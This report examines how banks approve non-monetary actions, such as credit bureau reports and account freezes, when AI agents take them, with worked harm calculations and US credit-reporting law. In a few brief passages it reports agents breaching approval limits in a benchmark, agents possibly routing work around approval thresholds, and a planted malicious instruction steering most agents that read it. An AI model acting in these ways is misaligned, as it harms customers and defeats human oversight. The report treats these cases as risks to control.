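# Non-monetary bank actions by AI agents that are hard to undo

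## Bank approvals, AI agents and what it means to undo an action

A non-monetary bank action is one that transfers little or no money but changes a customer's record, access, legal position or privacy. Examples include telling a credit bureau that someone missed a payment and freezing an account. Bank staff have always taken such actions, and banks are now giving AI agents software tools that can take some of them too. Banks' existing approval rules tend to sort actions by the amount of money at stake. This works tolerably for payments, but less well for actions that involve no money and whose effect on the customer may last for years.

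### How an agent acts

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, some of which change records or send messages. The model itself only produces text, so engineers give it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a few fields to fill in. A tool that blocks a card, for example, might need a card number and a reason. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request that names it and fills in its fields. The software around the model, called the harness, checks the request against the agent's permissions and runs it on the bank's systems under the agent's login. The model receives the result as text and chooses its next step, and this repeats until the task ends.

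The model therefore never touches a customer's record directly, and the bank can intervene between the two. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists controls that work at this point. The bank can leave a dangerous tool out of the catalogue, issue a login that can only read, or hold a call until a person approves it. The paper is a working draft, and its first author is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervises US national banks. A call that looks up a balance and a call that files a report with the government have the same form, a name and some fields, so someone at the bank has to add information about how serious the consequences of each call are.

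An agent that drafts or recommends produces text that a person can delete, but the same model may also execute, which means changing a record or sending a message. Hsu and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, with examples that show where drafting ends and executing begins. Near the bottom, a relationship manager asks a tool to draft a client email, then edits and sends it personally. In the middle, a loan-origination agent pulls a credit file, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems. Further up, a trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts by itself and escalates those it cannot classify. At the top, a card-fraud system approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds, following pre-set rules, and a person learns of it afterwards.

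The loan-origination case is the hard one to classify. If the person approves everything by reflex, the agent is in effect executing alone, and Hsu and colleagues would classify it that way whatever its settings. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, warn of this rubber-stamping, especially where staff handle large volumes.

### Maker-checker and the approval matrix

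Banks have long required a pause before a change to their records. Under the maker-checker rule, one party prepares an action and a different one approves it. Typically, the maker's entry waits in a queue and has no effect on the account until the checker releases it. The software stops one login from doing both. The rule guards against fraud, since a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and against ordinary mistakes. Banks devised it for pairs of people, but the maker can also be an AI agent.

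Checking every action with equal care would be slow and expensive, so banks reserve senior checkers for certain actions. A value-based approval matrix is a table that sets who must approve an action, based on the amount of money involved. The bands below are invented for illustration, and a real bank would set its own.

| Amount | Who prepares | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Clerk or software | Nobody beforehand; a supervisor samples afterwards |
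| Over $1,000, up to $25,000 | Clerk or software | Team supervisor |
| Over $25,000, up to $500,000 | Clerk | Department head |
| Over $500,000 | Manager | Two senior officers |

Under this matrix, a $400 refund goes straight through and a $2 million transfer needs two signatures. Amounts are a misleading guide for an action like a report to a credit bureau, which has no amount to look up and so falls into the lowest band or outside the matrix entirely. The matrix has a weakness with payments too. Goss and colleagues raise the possibility that several agents working together could learn to route work around approval thresholds, even if each step complied with policy on its own and nobody had told any agent to evade a control. They present this as a risk to plan for and report no case of it.

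### Five kinds of non-monetary action

Credit bureau reporting is the most routine of these actions. Lenders and other firms that supply information about consumers to a credit bureau are called furnishers. They report a customer's payment history, which other lenders check when that customer next applies for credit.

Freezing an account stops the customer from using it but leaves the money in place. Closing an account ends it and any payments the customer had set up through it.

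Disclosing data means passing personal information, such as a statement or an identity document, to someone outside the bank. It may be deliberate, as when a bank answers a court order, or accidental, as when someone mistypes an address.

A binding notice is a message that changes what the bank and the customer owe each other, such as a demand for immediate repayment of a whole loan or a written promise to waive a debt.

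Banks send regulatory reports to the government. The best known is the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential notice of possible crime.

### What undoing means

People use "undo" loosely for both reversal and compensation, which causes trouble when discussing these actions. Reversal restores the state that existed before the action. Compensation offsets the action later without restoring that state, for example through a correction letter or a payment. If an agent adds a wrong note to an internal file, a colleague can reverse the action by deleting the note before anyone reads it. But if the agent emails a customer to say that a loan is in default and the bank follows up with an apology, the apology is compensation, because the customer has still read the first email.

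The commit point is the moment after which the bank can no longer stop or withdraw the action on its own. A remedy may still exist after that, but it depends on someone else, such as the credit bureau, the recipient, the customer or perhaps a court. The commit point is not always the moment of the agent's tool call. An email reaches it roughly when it leaves the bank, but a credit bureau entry may wait in a file that the bank sends days later, and staff can remove the entry until then. Residual harm is the harm that remains after the bank has corrected the error.

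An action can resist undoing for four reasons:

- The bank cannot restore the record. After closing an account it may be able to open a new one, yet be unable to bring back the old account number and the payments attached to it.
- The law does not let the bank withdraw the action. A bank that has validly given notice to end a credit line may need the customer's agreement to take the notice back.
- Others already hold the information. A statement sent to the wrong person stays in that person's inbox, whatever the bank asks them to do with it.
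- The harm happens before the correction. A customer whose account the bank freezes on Thursday and releases on Monday has still missed Friday's rent.

These reasons often occur together, and they call for different remedies. A bank can ask a credit bureau to correct a false default, but by then another lender may have copied the entry and refused a mortgage because of it. Acting quickly helps with a freeze, because the customer can pay bills again sooner, but it does little about an email that a stranger has already read.

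### What agents do in banks in 2026

Most public accounts of bank agents come from banks or from companies that sell them technology, and they give more detail about time saved than about permissions. Hsu and colleagues point out that no published standard yet specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously it may act and how it is contained. Sorting the deployments into those that draft and those that execute therefore requires some inference.

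BNY, the New York bank that clears most US Treasury bills, has published the most detail. According to OpenAI, 20,000 BNY employees are building agents on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, which supports more than 125 live use cases. Those figures date from December 2025 or earlier. They reflect employees' enthusiasm for agents more than the authority agents have been given, since an agent that summarises documents counts the same as one that changes records. Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm* is more specific, describing nearly 140 "digital employees", each a group of agents with a login, an employee number and a human supervisor.

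One of these agents repairs cross-border payments. It reads a vendor's address, uses a mapping service to determine which country a place name such as "York" refers to, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Checks that used to take five or six minutes now finish in under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Another agent handles client inquiries about payments by pulling records from several systems and drafting a reply, which a human manager reviews before it is sent. *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) also highlights this review step from Microsoft's case study, published in May. Both agents work under maker-checker controls, with software as the maker and a person as the checker.

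In the same case study, Microsoft gives too little attention to the fact that reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's work. The team attributed this to old habits rather than errors and responded with coaching and retraining. That may be right, but Hsu and colleagues treat rejections and edits as part of the evidence that a human check is real. Before a bank trains reviewers to reject and edit less, it should be sure they are doing so out of habit rather than judgement.

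BNY also has at least one agent that executes changes. Microsoft's *Meet the inaugural class of the Frontier Firm AI Initiative* describes a digital engineer that scans the bank's code for possible improvements and can write and implement the simpler ones. Code is a relatively safe place to start, because engineers keep earlier versions and can usually restore them. Even so, Hsu and colleagues cite a February 2026 figure from Stripe, a payments company, of more than 1,300 agent-written code changes merged each week, all after human review.

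DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has deployed both AI agents that only draft and agents that act. In August 2026 it began giving around 1,500 relationship and credit risk managers a set of the drafting kind, as finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reported. These agents perform more than 70 tasks and produce the first draft of a corporate credit memo, which the managers then question and refine. DBS hopes to cut the time managers spend on such work by at least 30%.

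The bank's customer-facing assistants go further, at least as announced. DBS (2026) announced in July that DBS Joy, its assistant for companies, had become "fully agentic" in Singapore, where it has 350,000 corporate users. The announcement gives modest examples, such as checking whether a payment went through or how much the company paid in fees. An agent that answers such questions calls tools and reads records but changes nothing. DBS planned a larger step for the fourth quarter of 2026, when digibot, its assistant for individuals, was to start handling fee-waiver requests and blocking or replacing cards. Blocking a card changes a customer's access without moving money, so it is a non-monetary action, though a mild one. The assistant acts only on the instructions of a customer who has logged in.

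Banks' use of AI agents is growing faster than public information about what the agents are authorized to do. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, Anthropic's model, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). That figure does not by itself establish whether Claude sorts the emails, drafts replies or sends anything. The difference matters at that volume, because an error in one email out of ten thousand would still mean 12 errors a day.

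None of the BNY or DBS agents described above reports customers to credit bureaus, serves binding notices or files with the authorities on its own. Hsu and colleagues, who grade twelve classes of agent action by how hard they are to reverse, are similarly cautious in a worked example. Their hypothetical agent investigates money-laundering alerts from start to finish. It may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome, but it may not make a regulatory filing, close the case, notify the customer, freeze an account, contact a third party or share customer data outside the case. An approval matrix would cover almost none of these prohibited steps, because almost none has an amount attached.

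### Customers' own agents

The agents above all work for banks, but customers have begun to use their own, which log in with the customer's password and act for them. In October 2026, large US banks started to shut these agents out. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Many banks cannot tell whether a person or an agent is operating an account, or whether the customer authorised what the agent is doing. Most banks are settling on read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not act on them.

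The banks' stated reasons concern money and liability. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) summarises Bank of America's position, which is that a human should approve money leaving an account and that the bank's limits will stay until it has worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. JPMorgan spoke of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. The banks also have a commercial interest in restricting agents, because even an agent that works perfectly threatens their income if it moves idle cash to a better account. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year.

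The dispute over customers' agents is thus mainly about payments, where an approval matrix can at least go by the amount. It is also about whether the customer authorised the action. When a bank's own agent wrongly freezes an account or reports a default, the customer has usually authorised nothing and may not find out until a payment fails or another lender turns them down.

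## Why approval by amount misses these actions

A value-based approval matrix assigns an approver based only on the amount of an action. Reporting a customer's default to a credit bureau has an amount of zero, and so does correcting the spelling of the customer's street. In the earlier sample matrix, neither action needs approval beforehand. Changing the bands does not help, because two actions with the same amount always get the same approver. If the bank required a supervisor to approve everything from zero upwards, the supervisor would have to check every spelling correction as well as the default report. Some software leaves the amount field empty instead of entering a zero, and then the outcome depends on whether a programmer chose to treat an empty field as zero, as an error or as a reason to skip the check.

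The matrix fails here most obviously because these actions have no amount, but there are three other reasons. Most of the loss falls on customers and other outsiders, software can repeat one fault across thousands of records, and some of the controls the bank relies on were part of people's jobs and never in the matrix.

### Expected harm

A simple formula shows what the matrix ought to be tracking. The expected harm of one action is

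p × (h × T + R)

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, h is the harm per day while the error stands, T is the number of days until the bank corrects it, and R is the residual harm. The formula counts harm to anyone, including people who are not the bank's customers.

For payments, the amount is a fair stand-in for p, h, T and R combined. If x dollars go to the wrong account, someone loses the use of that money until it is returned, so h grows with x. If the recipient spends some of it, R is the part of x that the bank fails to recover. Doubling the payment therefore roughly doubles the harm. Payments also differ in p and T, but their amounts range from a few dollars to many millions, which usually outweighs those differences. In a non-monetary action, x is zero while h and R can be large, so the amount no longer indicates the harm.

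The figures below are invented. They compare a large transfer to the wrong account inside the same bank, which staff can reverse, with a false report of a default.

| | Internal transfer | False default report |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $5,000,000 | $0 |
| p, chance of error | 1% | 1% |
| h, harm per day | $600 (lost interest) | $20 (dearer or refused credit) |
| T, days until correction | 1 | 60 |
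| R, residual harm | $100 (staff time) | $6,000 (a costlier mortgage, already signed) |
| Harm if wrong, h × T + R | $700 | $7,200 |
| Expected harm | $7 | $72 |
| Approval under the matrix | Two senior officers | Nobody beforehand |

The report has about ten times the expected harm of the transfer but gets no prior approval. The transfer would have to go unnoticed for about twelve days to match it. Even if the residual harm, R, is zero instead of $6,000, the report's expected harm is still higher, at $12 against $7. If the $5 million left the bank and never came back, however, the transfer's expected harm would be around $50,000, and the matrix's two-signature requirement would be justified.

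Correcting the false report in 10 days instead of 60 lowers its expected harm only from $72 to $62, because most of the harm remains after the correction. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formal argument that controls that detect or reverse errors cannot be enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than the bank is willing to bear. The bank then has to prevent the action, either by denying the agent permission or by sending the action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

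In April 2024, Citigroup staff credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, a huge error that did little harm. Two employees missed it and a third noticed it 90 minutes after posting, Fortune (2025) reported. The bank reversed the entry several hours later and no funds left the bank, according to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*. In the formula, T was a matter of hours and R was close to zero. The case is also a warning about p, since a second person's check did not stop even an error this large.

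*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking work, included nine tasks in which the agent had to get approval for a specific action and amount. Among attempts in which the agent executed the action, Gemini broke the approval requirement in 17 of 64, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini had approval for only $43,650 but transferred $51,800, even though it read a revised request as still pending. These are breaches of procedure on payments, so they don't give a value of p for false default reports, but they suggest that the 1% in the table may be too low for some agents.

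### Losses that fall on other people

In the example, the bank loses almost nothing from the false report. The customer pays more for a mortgage and a second lender turns away a good borrower, but neither loss appears in the bank's accounts unless somebody complains successfully or sues.

Banks' own records of past losses have the same gap. The international capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2024) require larger banks to collect data on operational losses, meaning losses from mistakes, fraud and failed systems. The threshold is €20,000 per event, though national supervisors may raise it to €100,000 for calculating these banks' average annual losses. The loss is what the event costs the bank in charges to its profits, legal expenses and repairs. The listed event types include incorrect client records and inaccurate external reports, but both carry the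 qualification "loss incurred". A $7,200 harm to a customer would not count, because it is below the threshold and the customer bears the loss.

The capital rules are meant to make sure that banks can absorb their own losses, so none of this is a defect in them. It becomes a problem if a bank uses the same data to decide which agent actions need approval. False default reports would then look nearly harmless until a large group of customers won a settlement, and the bank might not record the legal reserve for that until years after the first report.

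### One fault across many records

An agent that reports one default will probably report thousands. Suppose it prepares a batch of n = 10,000 reports, each with a 1% chance of error and $7,200 of harm if wrong. Expected harm is n × p × (h × T + R), or $720,000, whether the errors are independent or come from a single shared fault, but the two cases look very different in practice.

If errors are independent, about 100 reports in a batch are wrong, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. When one shared fault causes the errors, 99 batches out of 100 have no errors, but every report in the remaining batch is false, which costs $72 million. An example would be a misread code that marks every borrower on a payment holiday as in default. Honda's American finance arm made roughly this mistake.

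A per-item limit cannot distinguish these cases, because it applies to one record at a time and each record looks the same in both. A daily limit on the total also fails when the amounts are zero, because the total stays at zero however many records there are. The supervisor's sampling in the lowest band of the matrix comes too late if the file has already gone to the bureau. Sampling before release would work rather well. Twenty records from a batch with independent errors contain only 0.2 errors on average, but any record from the faulty batch could reveal the fault, provided the reviewer can recognise it.

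Even where every action has an amount, actions approved separately can together exceed the total a company is willing to risk. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated fifty purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to bear $250,000 of exposure in a day. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy at once. Per-order checks approved every purchase and no agent made a mistake, but the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents, exposure stayed within the limit, and with a thousand it reached 48 times the limit.

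The simulation also included a circuit breaker, which halted the agents once losses reached the limit. It worked almost perfectly when news of losses was instant, but exposure reached 2.2 times the limit when the news was late. Banks learn of false default reports very late, often when a customer complains after being refused a loan.

The simulation assumes that agents react alike, so Mohammadi also examined records of real agents in public tests. In one set, researchers had planted a single malicious instruction in a resource that many agents read while doing different jobs. The instruction led an average of 84% of the agents to take the same outside action, and never fewer than 48%. Banks that build many agents on one platform are exposed to this kind of shared failure. Hsu and colleagues point out that an over-broad login template would affect every agent on the platform at once, but would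 not show up in an assessment of any single agent.

### Controls that nobody wrote into the matrix

Before agents, staff did in practice check default reports, even though the reports had no amount attached. A clerk in the collections team typed each one and might remember that the borrower had phoned on Monday about a payment holiday. Doubtful cases might go to a committee that met once a week. The work was also slow, which limited how much damage anyone could do before a colleague noticed. Few people would have called any of this a control, and it was easy to believe that the approval matrix was preventing mistakes.

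When an agent takes over the task, engineers can copy the matrix into software, but the clerk's memory and the weekly meeting are lost. The clerk's slowness is lost too, and that loss is the easiest to put in numbers. Suppose a clerk handles 80 reports a day and somebody spots a fault common to all of them after three days. By then 240 customers have false defaults, at a cost of about $1.7 million on the figures above. An agent could finish all 10,000 reports in a morning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, lists the failures expected from systems of many agents, including human oversight that becomes saturated faster than people can intervene.

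Adding a second agent as checker restores less protection than it seems to. Two people who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated. If they share a blind spot, both may miss one in ten, and the second check adds nothing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that any two-party approval depends on reviewers who bring different context and make largely uncorrelated errors, whereas agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. People can share them too, as the two Citigroup employees may have done. But a bank can choose a human checker from another department with different habits, which it can't do when the checker is a second copy of the same model.

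### What waiting is worth

The slow manual process also gave the bank time to learn more before it committed itself. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied the value of such time in irreversible decisions, such as whether to clear a forest. Leaving the trees standing for now keeps the choice open until more is known about what the forest is worth. Economists call the gain from keeping it open quasi-option value, or simply option value.

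Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set this out with two periods. Let A be the later benefit of having acted and K the later benefit of having held back, both uncertain today. Then

option value = E[max(A, K)] − max(E[A], E[K])

where E means the average over what might turn out to be true. In the first term the decision-maker learns the facts and then picks the better course. In the second the choice comes first, on averages alone. Choosing with the facts in hand can't do worse on average, so option value is never negative. It can be large even when acting looks much better. In their partly hypothetical example of a Mexican tract with a wild relative of corn, developing the land promised future benefits of $3.1 billion against $0.76 billion for preserving it, and the option value was still $328 million.

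The same sum works for a default report, again with invented figures. Suppose a true report is worth $100 to other lenders and a false one does $7,200 of harm, with p at 1%. Reporting at once is worth $99 − $72 = $27 on average, and never reporting is worth nothing. If the bank can hold the report for ten days and find every error, the average rises to $99, so the option value is $72. If the check finds only 80% of errors, the gain falls to $57.60. More generally, waiting pays when

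p × q × (h × T + R) > the cost of waiting

where q is the share of errors that the bank catches in the meantime. The cost of waiting includes staff time and any loans that others make without knowing of a real default.

If q is zero, the delay has only downsides. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the general point that waiting gains nothing when it cannot resolve the uncertainty. Holding a report in a queue for ten days does not help the customer if nobody looks at it. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the facts emerge whether or not anyone acts. That assumption may not hold in a bank, since a borrower who doesn't know about the coming report has no reason to dispute it. Sending the borrower a warning letter first would raise q without passing the commit point.

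Delay can also cost far more than it saves, which a rule that always favours delay fails to take into account. Suppose an agent sees someone emptying an account and estimates a 20% chance that it is the customer. A wrongful freeze would do $500 of harm, while an hour's delay would lose $10,000 to a thief. On average, waiting an hour to phone the customer saves at most $100 and costs $8,000, so the agent should freeze the account. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, makes the corresponding point about climate policy, where both acting and holding back can bring irreversible losses.

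The calculations of Fisher and Hanemann and of the OECD use expected values throughout, but they add the option of waiting, which a simple comparison of "act" and "don't act" leaves out. *Metis AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from this literature that systems built to maximise expected utility are the wrong kind of system for irreversible choices. An agent whose tools include "report" and "close the case" but not "hold and ask" also lacks the option of waiting.

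The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. The same may well be true of banks, where there are no agreed figures for h and R.

### Giving each action a notional price

A bank could assign a value to actions that have no monetary amount. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes something close to this for agents that deal with customers. Every action gets a value v, usually in currency, and the agent may act alone only if v is at or below a ceiling. Anything higher goes to a person. Non-monetary actions, such as suspending an account, get a score on a severity scale that the institution defines, and the same ceiling applies to them. A second ceiling limits the total over a rolling period, because many small actions can add up.

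Pricing the harm lets the bank keep its existing software and approvers. It also makes someone write down how much harm a false default report does, so others can dispute the figure. If each report is priced at $7,200, the harm if it is wrong, a single report goes to a team supervisor, while a batch of 10,000 comes to $72 million and needs approval from two senior officers. The price has to be the full harm rather than the expected harm of $72, because a payment matrix also uses the full amount without discounting it for the chance of error. At $72, each report would again go through without approval.

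Someone has to decide how much each action deducts from a running budget, though, and the effects of setting a deduction too low are hard to notice. In Mohammadi's simulation, which used such a budget instead of per-order checks, deducting half the proper amount led to overshoots in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the ledger. Deducting four times the proper amount let through only 5% of the proposed business by value, which is also bad, but staff would notice it within the day. Banks should therefore set deductions high at first and lower them as evidence comes in, and they should not let the agent choose the category that determines the deduction.

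Aldridge and Krawciw use synthetic data to show how a money total can miss harm to customers. After retraining, a fraud model wrongly declined 25% of legitimate transactions in one group of customers, up from 11%, while the rate for everyone else fell to 5%. The total cost of errors rose by only 3% and did not trigger its alarm, partly because the harm had moved from one group to another, and partly because the cost table valued a wrongly declined transaction at a tenth of a missed fraud. A different monitor, which measured how confidently wrong the decisions were, caught the change.

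A single price also leaves out information that an approver needs. A $7,200 payment and a default report priced at $7,200 go to the same supervisor, who may be good at spotting odd payments but know little about credit files. The price also does not show whether the harm would stop once the bank corrected the error. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how far they can be undone, treats reversibility as an addition to severity, not a substitute for it, so a bank would have to record both.

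Sunstein argues that some losses differ in kind from money, so measuring both on one scale misdescribes those losses, even though they are not infinitely valuable. Giving a customer's new address to a violent former partner is such a loss. A bank could value this harm at $50,000 or $500,000, but under a rolling ceiling either figure would imply that one such disclosure is allowable in a week when little else counts toward the ceiling. Mohammadi allows for separate budgets where losses have no common unit, though the simulation did not test them.

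Giving these actions notional prices is better than valuing them at zero, and it helps in adding up the harm a batch could do. But notional prices work less well as the only basis for deciding who approves an action, so some banks and standard-setters now prefer ranking rules that start from the type of action and how far it can be undone.

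## Reporting customers to credit bureaus

Most large US lenders report their customers' loans every month to three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Reporting is voluntary, but lenders that report must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law. The report is a computer file with one row per account, and a single code in each row shows whether the customer pays on time. Banks also report to fraud and account-screening databases, which matter most when a bank closes an account.

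### From a late payment to a refused loan

*Johnson v. Freedom Mortgage Corporation* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit on a Minnesota mortgage payment, shows where such a code comes from. In April 2020 Lea Johnson mailed a cashier's cheque for $1,596.00 to cover a payment of $1,595.12 due on 1 May. The cheque carried the name of her co-borrower, Samantha Johnson, but no loan number. Freedom Mortgage had 34 customers with that name, and the cheque was 88 cents too large, so the company could not tell whose loan to credit and marked the payment as past due. The Johnsons sent a second cheque, which the company credited on 9 June, 39 days after the due date.

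A lender's servicing system, the software that tracks its loans, counts how many days a payment is overdue. Another program converts that count into a status code in Metro 2, the industry's standard format for monthly reports to credit bureaus. Code 11 means the account is current, 71 means it is 30 to 59 days late, and 97 means the lender has charged it off, or written off the balance as a loss. Banks generally charge off credit cards after 180 days and instalment loans after 120. For a delinquent account, the record must also include the date of first delinquency, which determines when the bureau must remove the item.

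Reporting a customer becomes hard to undo once the bank sends its monthly file to the credit bureau. The bank can still send a correction in the next monthly file, or sooner through an electronic form, but the bureau has to apply it and cannot recall reports it has already sold.

The bureau matches each row to a person and adds it to that person's file. Scoring software calculates a credit score from the file when a lender asks for one, so a correction improves later scores but not one a lender has already used. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (Fifth Circuit, 2025), Citibank confirmed to Equifax in July 2020 that its data on an account were accurate, although Equifax had received fraud referrals about the account. The next month, a lender refused the customer a home improvement loan after considering an Equifax report that listed a serious delinquency among its negative factors.

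An agent could introduce an error at almost any point along this path.

| Step | Possible error by an agent | What can still put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting payments | Credits a cheque to the wrong Samantha Johnson, so that one loan looks paid and another looks late | Staff can move the payment before the file goes out |
| Recording arrangements | Notes a payment holiday in free text, where the file-building program does not look | Staff can add the proper code before the file goes out |
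| Building the file | Translates "deferred" as "late" on every affected account | The bank can hold the file |
| Sending the file | Releases it before the checks have finished | A later correction, which the bureau must apply |
| Correcting | Tells the bureau but leaves the servicing system unchanged, so next month's file restores the error | The bank must fix its own record and correct the item again |
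| Answering disputes | Confirms an item because it matches the bank's record, which is itself wrong | The customer must dispute again or sue |

An agent that credits payments or writes notes can cause a false report even if it has no tool for contacting a bureau. If a bank requires approval only for sending the file to the bureau, it will miss the error unless the approver checks the file's contents.

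### What a furnisher has to do

Under the FCRA, a furnisher may not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. If it later finds that something it reported was inaccurate or incomplete, it must promptly correct the item and stop repeating the error. A regulation called the Furnisher Rule also requires it to have written policies for keeping the data accurate.

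A customer can dispute an item with the furnisher or with a bureau. A bureau must pass the dispute to the furnisher within five business days. The furnisher must then investigate, review what the bureau sent and reply before the bureau's deadline. That deadline is 30 days after the bureau received the dispute, or 45 if the customer sends more information in the meantime. A furnisher that finds the item wrong or incomplete, or cannot verify it, must amend, delete or block it.

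Under the FCRA, customers can sue a bank for mishandling a dispute that reached it through a credit bureau, but not for the original false report. Only federal agencies and state officials can enforce the duty to report accurately, as the Tenth Circuit explained in *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (2026). If a bank's agent reports a thousand false defaults, none of those customers can sue under the FCRA until they have found the error, disputed it through a bureau and had the dispute mishandled.

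Most negative items may stay on a credit report for seven years, and bankruptcies for ten. The seven years for a charged-off debt start 180 days after the delinquency began. Paying the debt changes its status but does not remove the item.

Defaults stay on credit files for six years in the UK, slightly less than in the US, but the rules on notice differ more. British lenders generally give a customer at least 28 days' notice before registering a default, so the customer has a chance to pay or point out a mistake first. A US bank has to give only a general written notice that it reports negative information, and it may do so up to 30 days after the first such report.

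### The Honda Finance order

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer lending law, ordered American Honda Finance Corporation, which finances Honda and Acura cars, to pay $12.8 million over its reports to credit bureaus. The company accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The case did not concern AI agents, but its findings are an unusually detailed account of how reporting faults spread across many accounts and how long they can take to fix.

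During the COVID-19 pandemic, Honda Finance let borrowers on nearly 85,000 accounts defer their payments and promised to go on reporting them as current. Between February 2020 and May 2021 it reported them as delinquent instead, which Congress had specifically prohibited in a pandemic relief law. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) does not give the cause of this error. It lists several other faults from the years 2019 to 2024:

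| What Honda Finance reported | Accounts, approximately |
|---|---|
| Deferred payments as delinquent | 85,000 |
| Paid accounts, first correctly and later as unpaid | 35,000 |
| Charge-offs without the amount charged off | 30,000 |
| A balance smaller than the amount past due | 4,000 |
| A status that contradicted the balance or the amount past due, because of a coding fault | 1,500 |
| Accounts as charged off and paid in full, then as open with a zero balance | 1,000 |
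| Delinquent accounts without the date of first delinquency | 170,000 |

The company also reported wrong closing dates for 15,519 accounts.

According to the order, Honda Finance supplied inaccurate or incomplete information on more than 300,000 "occasions", while the CFPB's press release gives the figure as about 300,000 people. The order's findings support a count of errors or accounts, not people. The rows above add up to about 326,500 accounts, but the same account may appear in more than one row, and a loan may have two borrowers. More than half of that total is accounts with missing dates, and Honda Finance had reported nothing else negative on nearly all of them. The number of people whose credit suffered could therefore be well below 300,000.

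Of the $12.8 million, $2.5 million is a penalty and $10.3 million is redress for consumers the company had unlawfully reported information about. Under the order, Honda Finance would later submit a plan proposing which of them would receive money and how much, which the CFPB could reject. Any money left over goes to the CFPB, which may use it for further redress or pass it to the Treasury. The order doesn't give the number of recipients, so it can't be used to calculate an average payment. In July 2025 the Student Borrower Protection Center (2025), an advocacy group, listed the Honda money among payments at risk because the CFPB's new leadership had been cancelling earlier settlements. The group did not report that the CFPB had cancelled this one.

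Honda Finance learned about the missing charge-off amounts in May 2021 and the impossible balances two months later, but did not finish fixing either until 2023. In June 2021 it found that the dates of first delinquency were missing, and it eventually decided that it could not supply them. A bank can correct a wrong code if it still knows the right one, but it may be unable to correct a report if it never recorded the right information or overwrote it.

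To dispute an item on their credit report directly with Honda Finance, customers had to prove their identity in two ways, which is more than the law requires. The company did not investigate if they failed to do so. It sent some results ten months after finishing the investigation. In other cases it told customers that it had verified the disputed information when it had changed it.

The order requires the company to check for errors every month after sending its files, and to correct or suppress the affected fields. A check before sending would be more useful because it comes before the commit point. Simple software could reject a row whose balance is smaller than the amount past due, but it would need the record of a borrower's payment holiday to detect that an ordinary-looking late payment fell under it.

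Careful use of automation might have prevented some of these cases. The CFPB had earlier ordered Hyundai's American lending arm to pay $19 million for repeated errors in its reports, and traced the errors partly to manual and outdated systems.

### What counts as a reasonable investigation

When a customer disputes an item through a bureau, the bureau sends the furnisher an electronic form with the data on file and the points in dispute. The furnisher returns it with the data confirmed or amended, as the Seventh Circuit described in *Tamara Frazier v. Equifax Information Services, LLC*. Courts judge the furnisher's response by what a reasonably prudent person would do in the circumstances. An agent could complete the form in seconds by confirming any disputed data that match the bank's own record, but that may not meet the standard. Several recent rulings have made the standard more definite.

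Asking the original creditor to confirm a disputed debt may not be enough. Shelby Roberts repeatedly disputed a $791.14 bill from a former landlord, partly for a new stove that she said the landlord had never bought. Each time, the debt collector asked the landlord whether the debt was valid and passed the answer on to the bureaus. A lower court dismissed her lawsuit because the dispute raised legal questions. The Fourth Circuit revived it in *Shelby Roberts v. Carter-Young, Inc* (2025), holding that legal disputes are not automatically excluded if the furnisher (here, the debt collector) can "objectively and readily" verify the error. By then Roberts had also sued the landlord, because she had been about to sell her house and could not rent anywhere else.

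A furnisher also takes a risk if it ignores evidence. Two months later, the Third Circuit ruled in *Ritz v. Equifax Information Services, LLC* (2025) that a jury could find a dispute investigation by Nissan's finance arm unreasonable, because its team had refused to consider evidence that its reporting might be wrong, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The ruling does not bind other courts. In 2023 the same court held in *Stefan Ingram v. Experian Information Solutions* that a furnisher may not dismiss a dispute as frivolous if a bureau forwarded it. Only the bureau may do that, although a furnisher may reject a frivolous dispute sent directly by a customer. An agent that screens out repetitive complaints would therefore need to check whether each one came from a bureau or directly from the customer.

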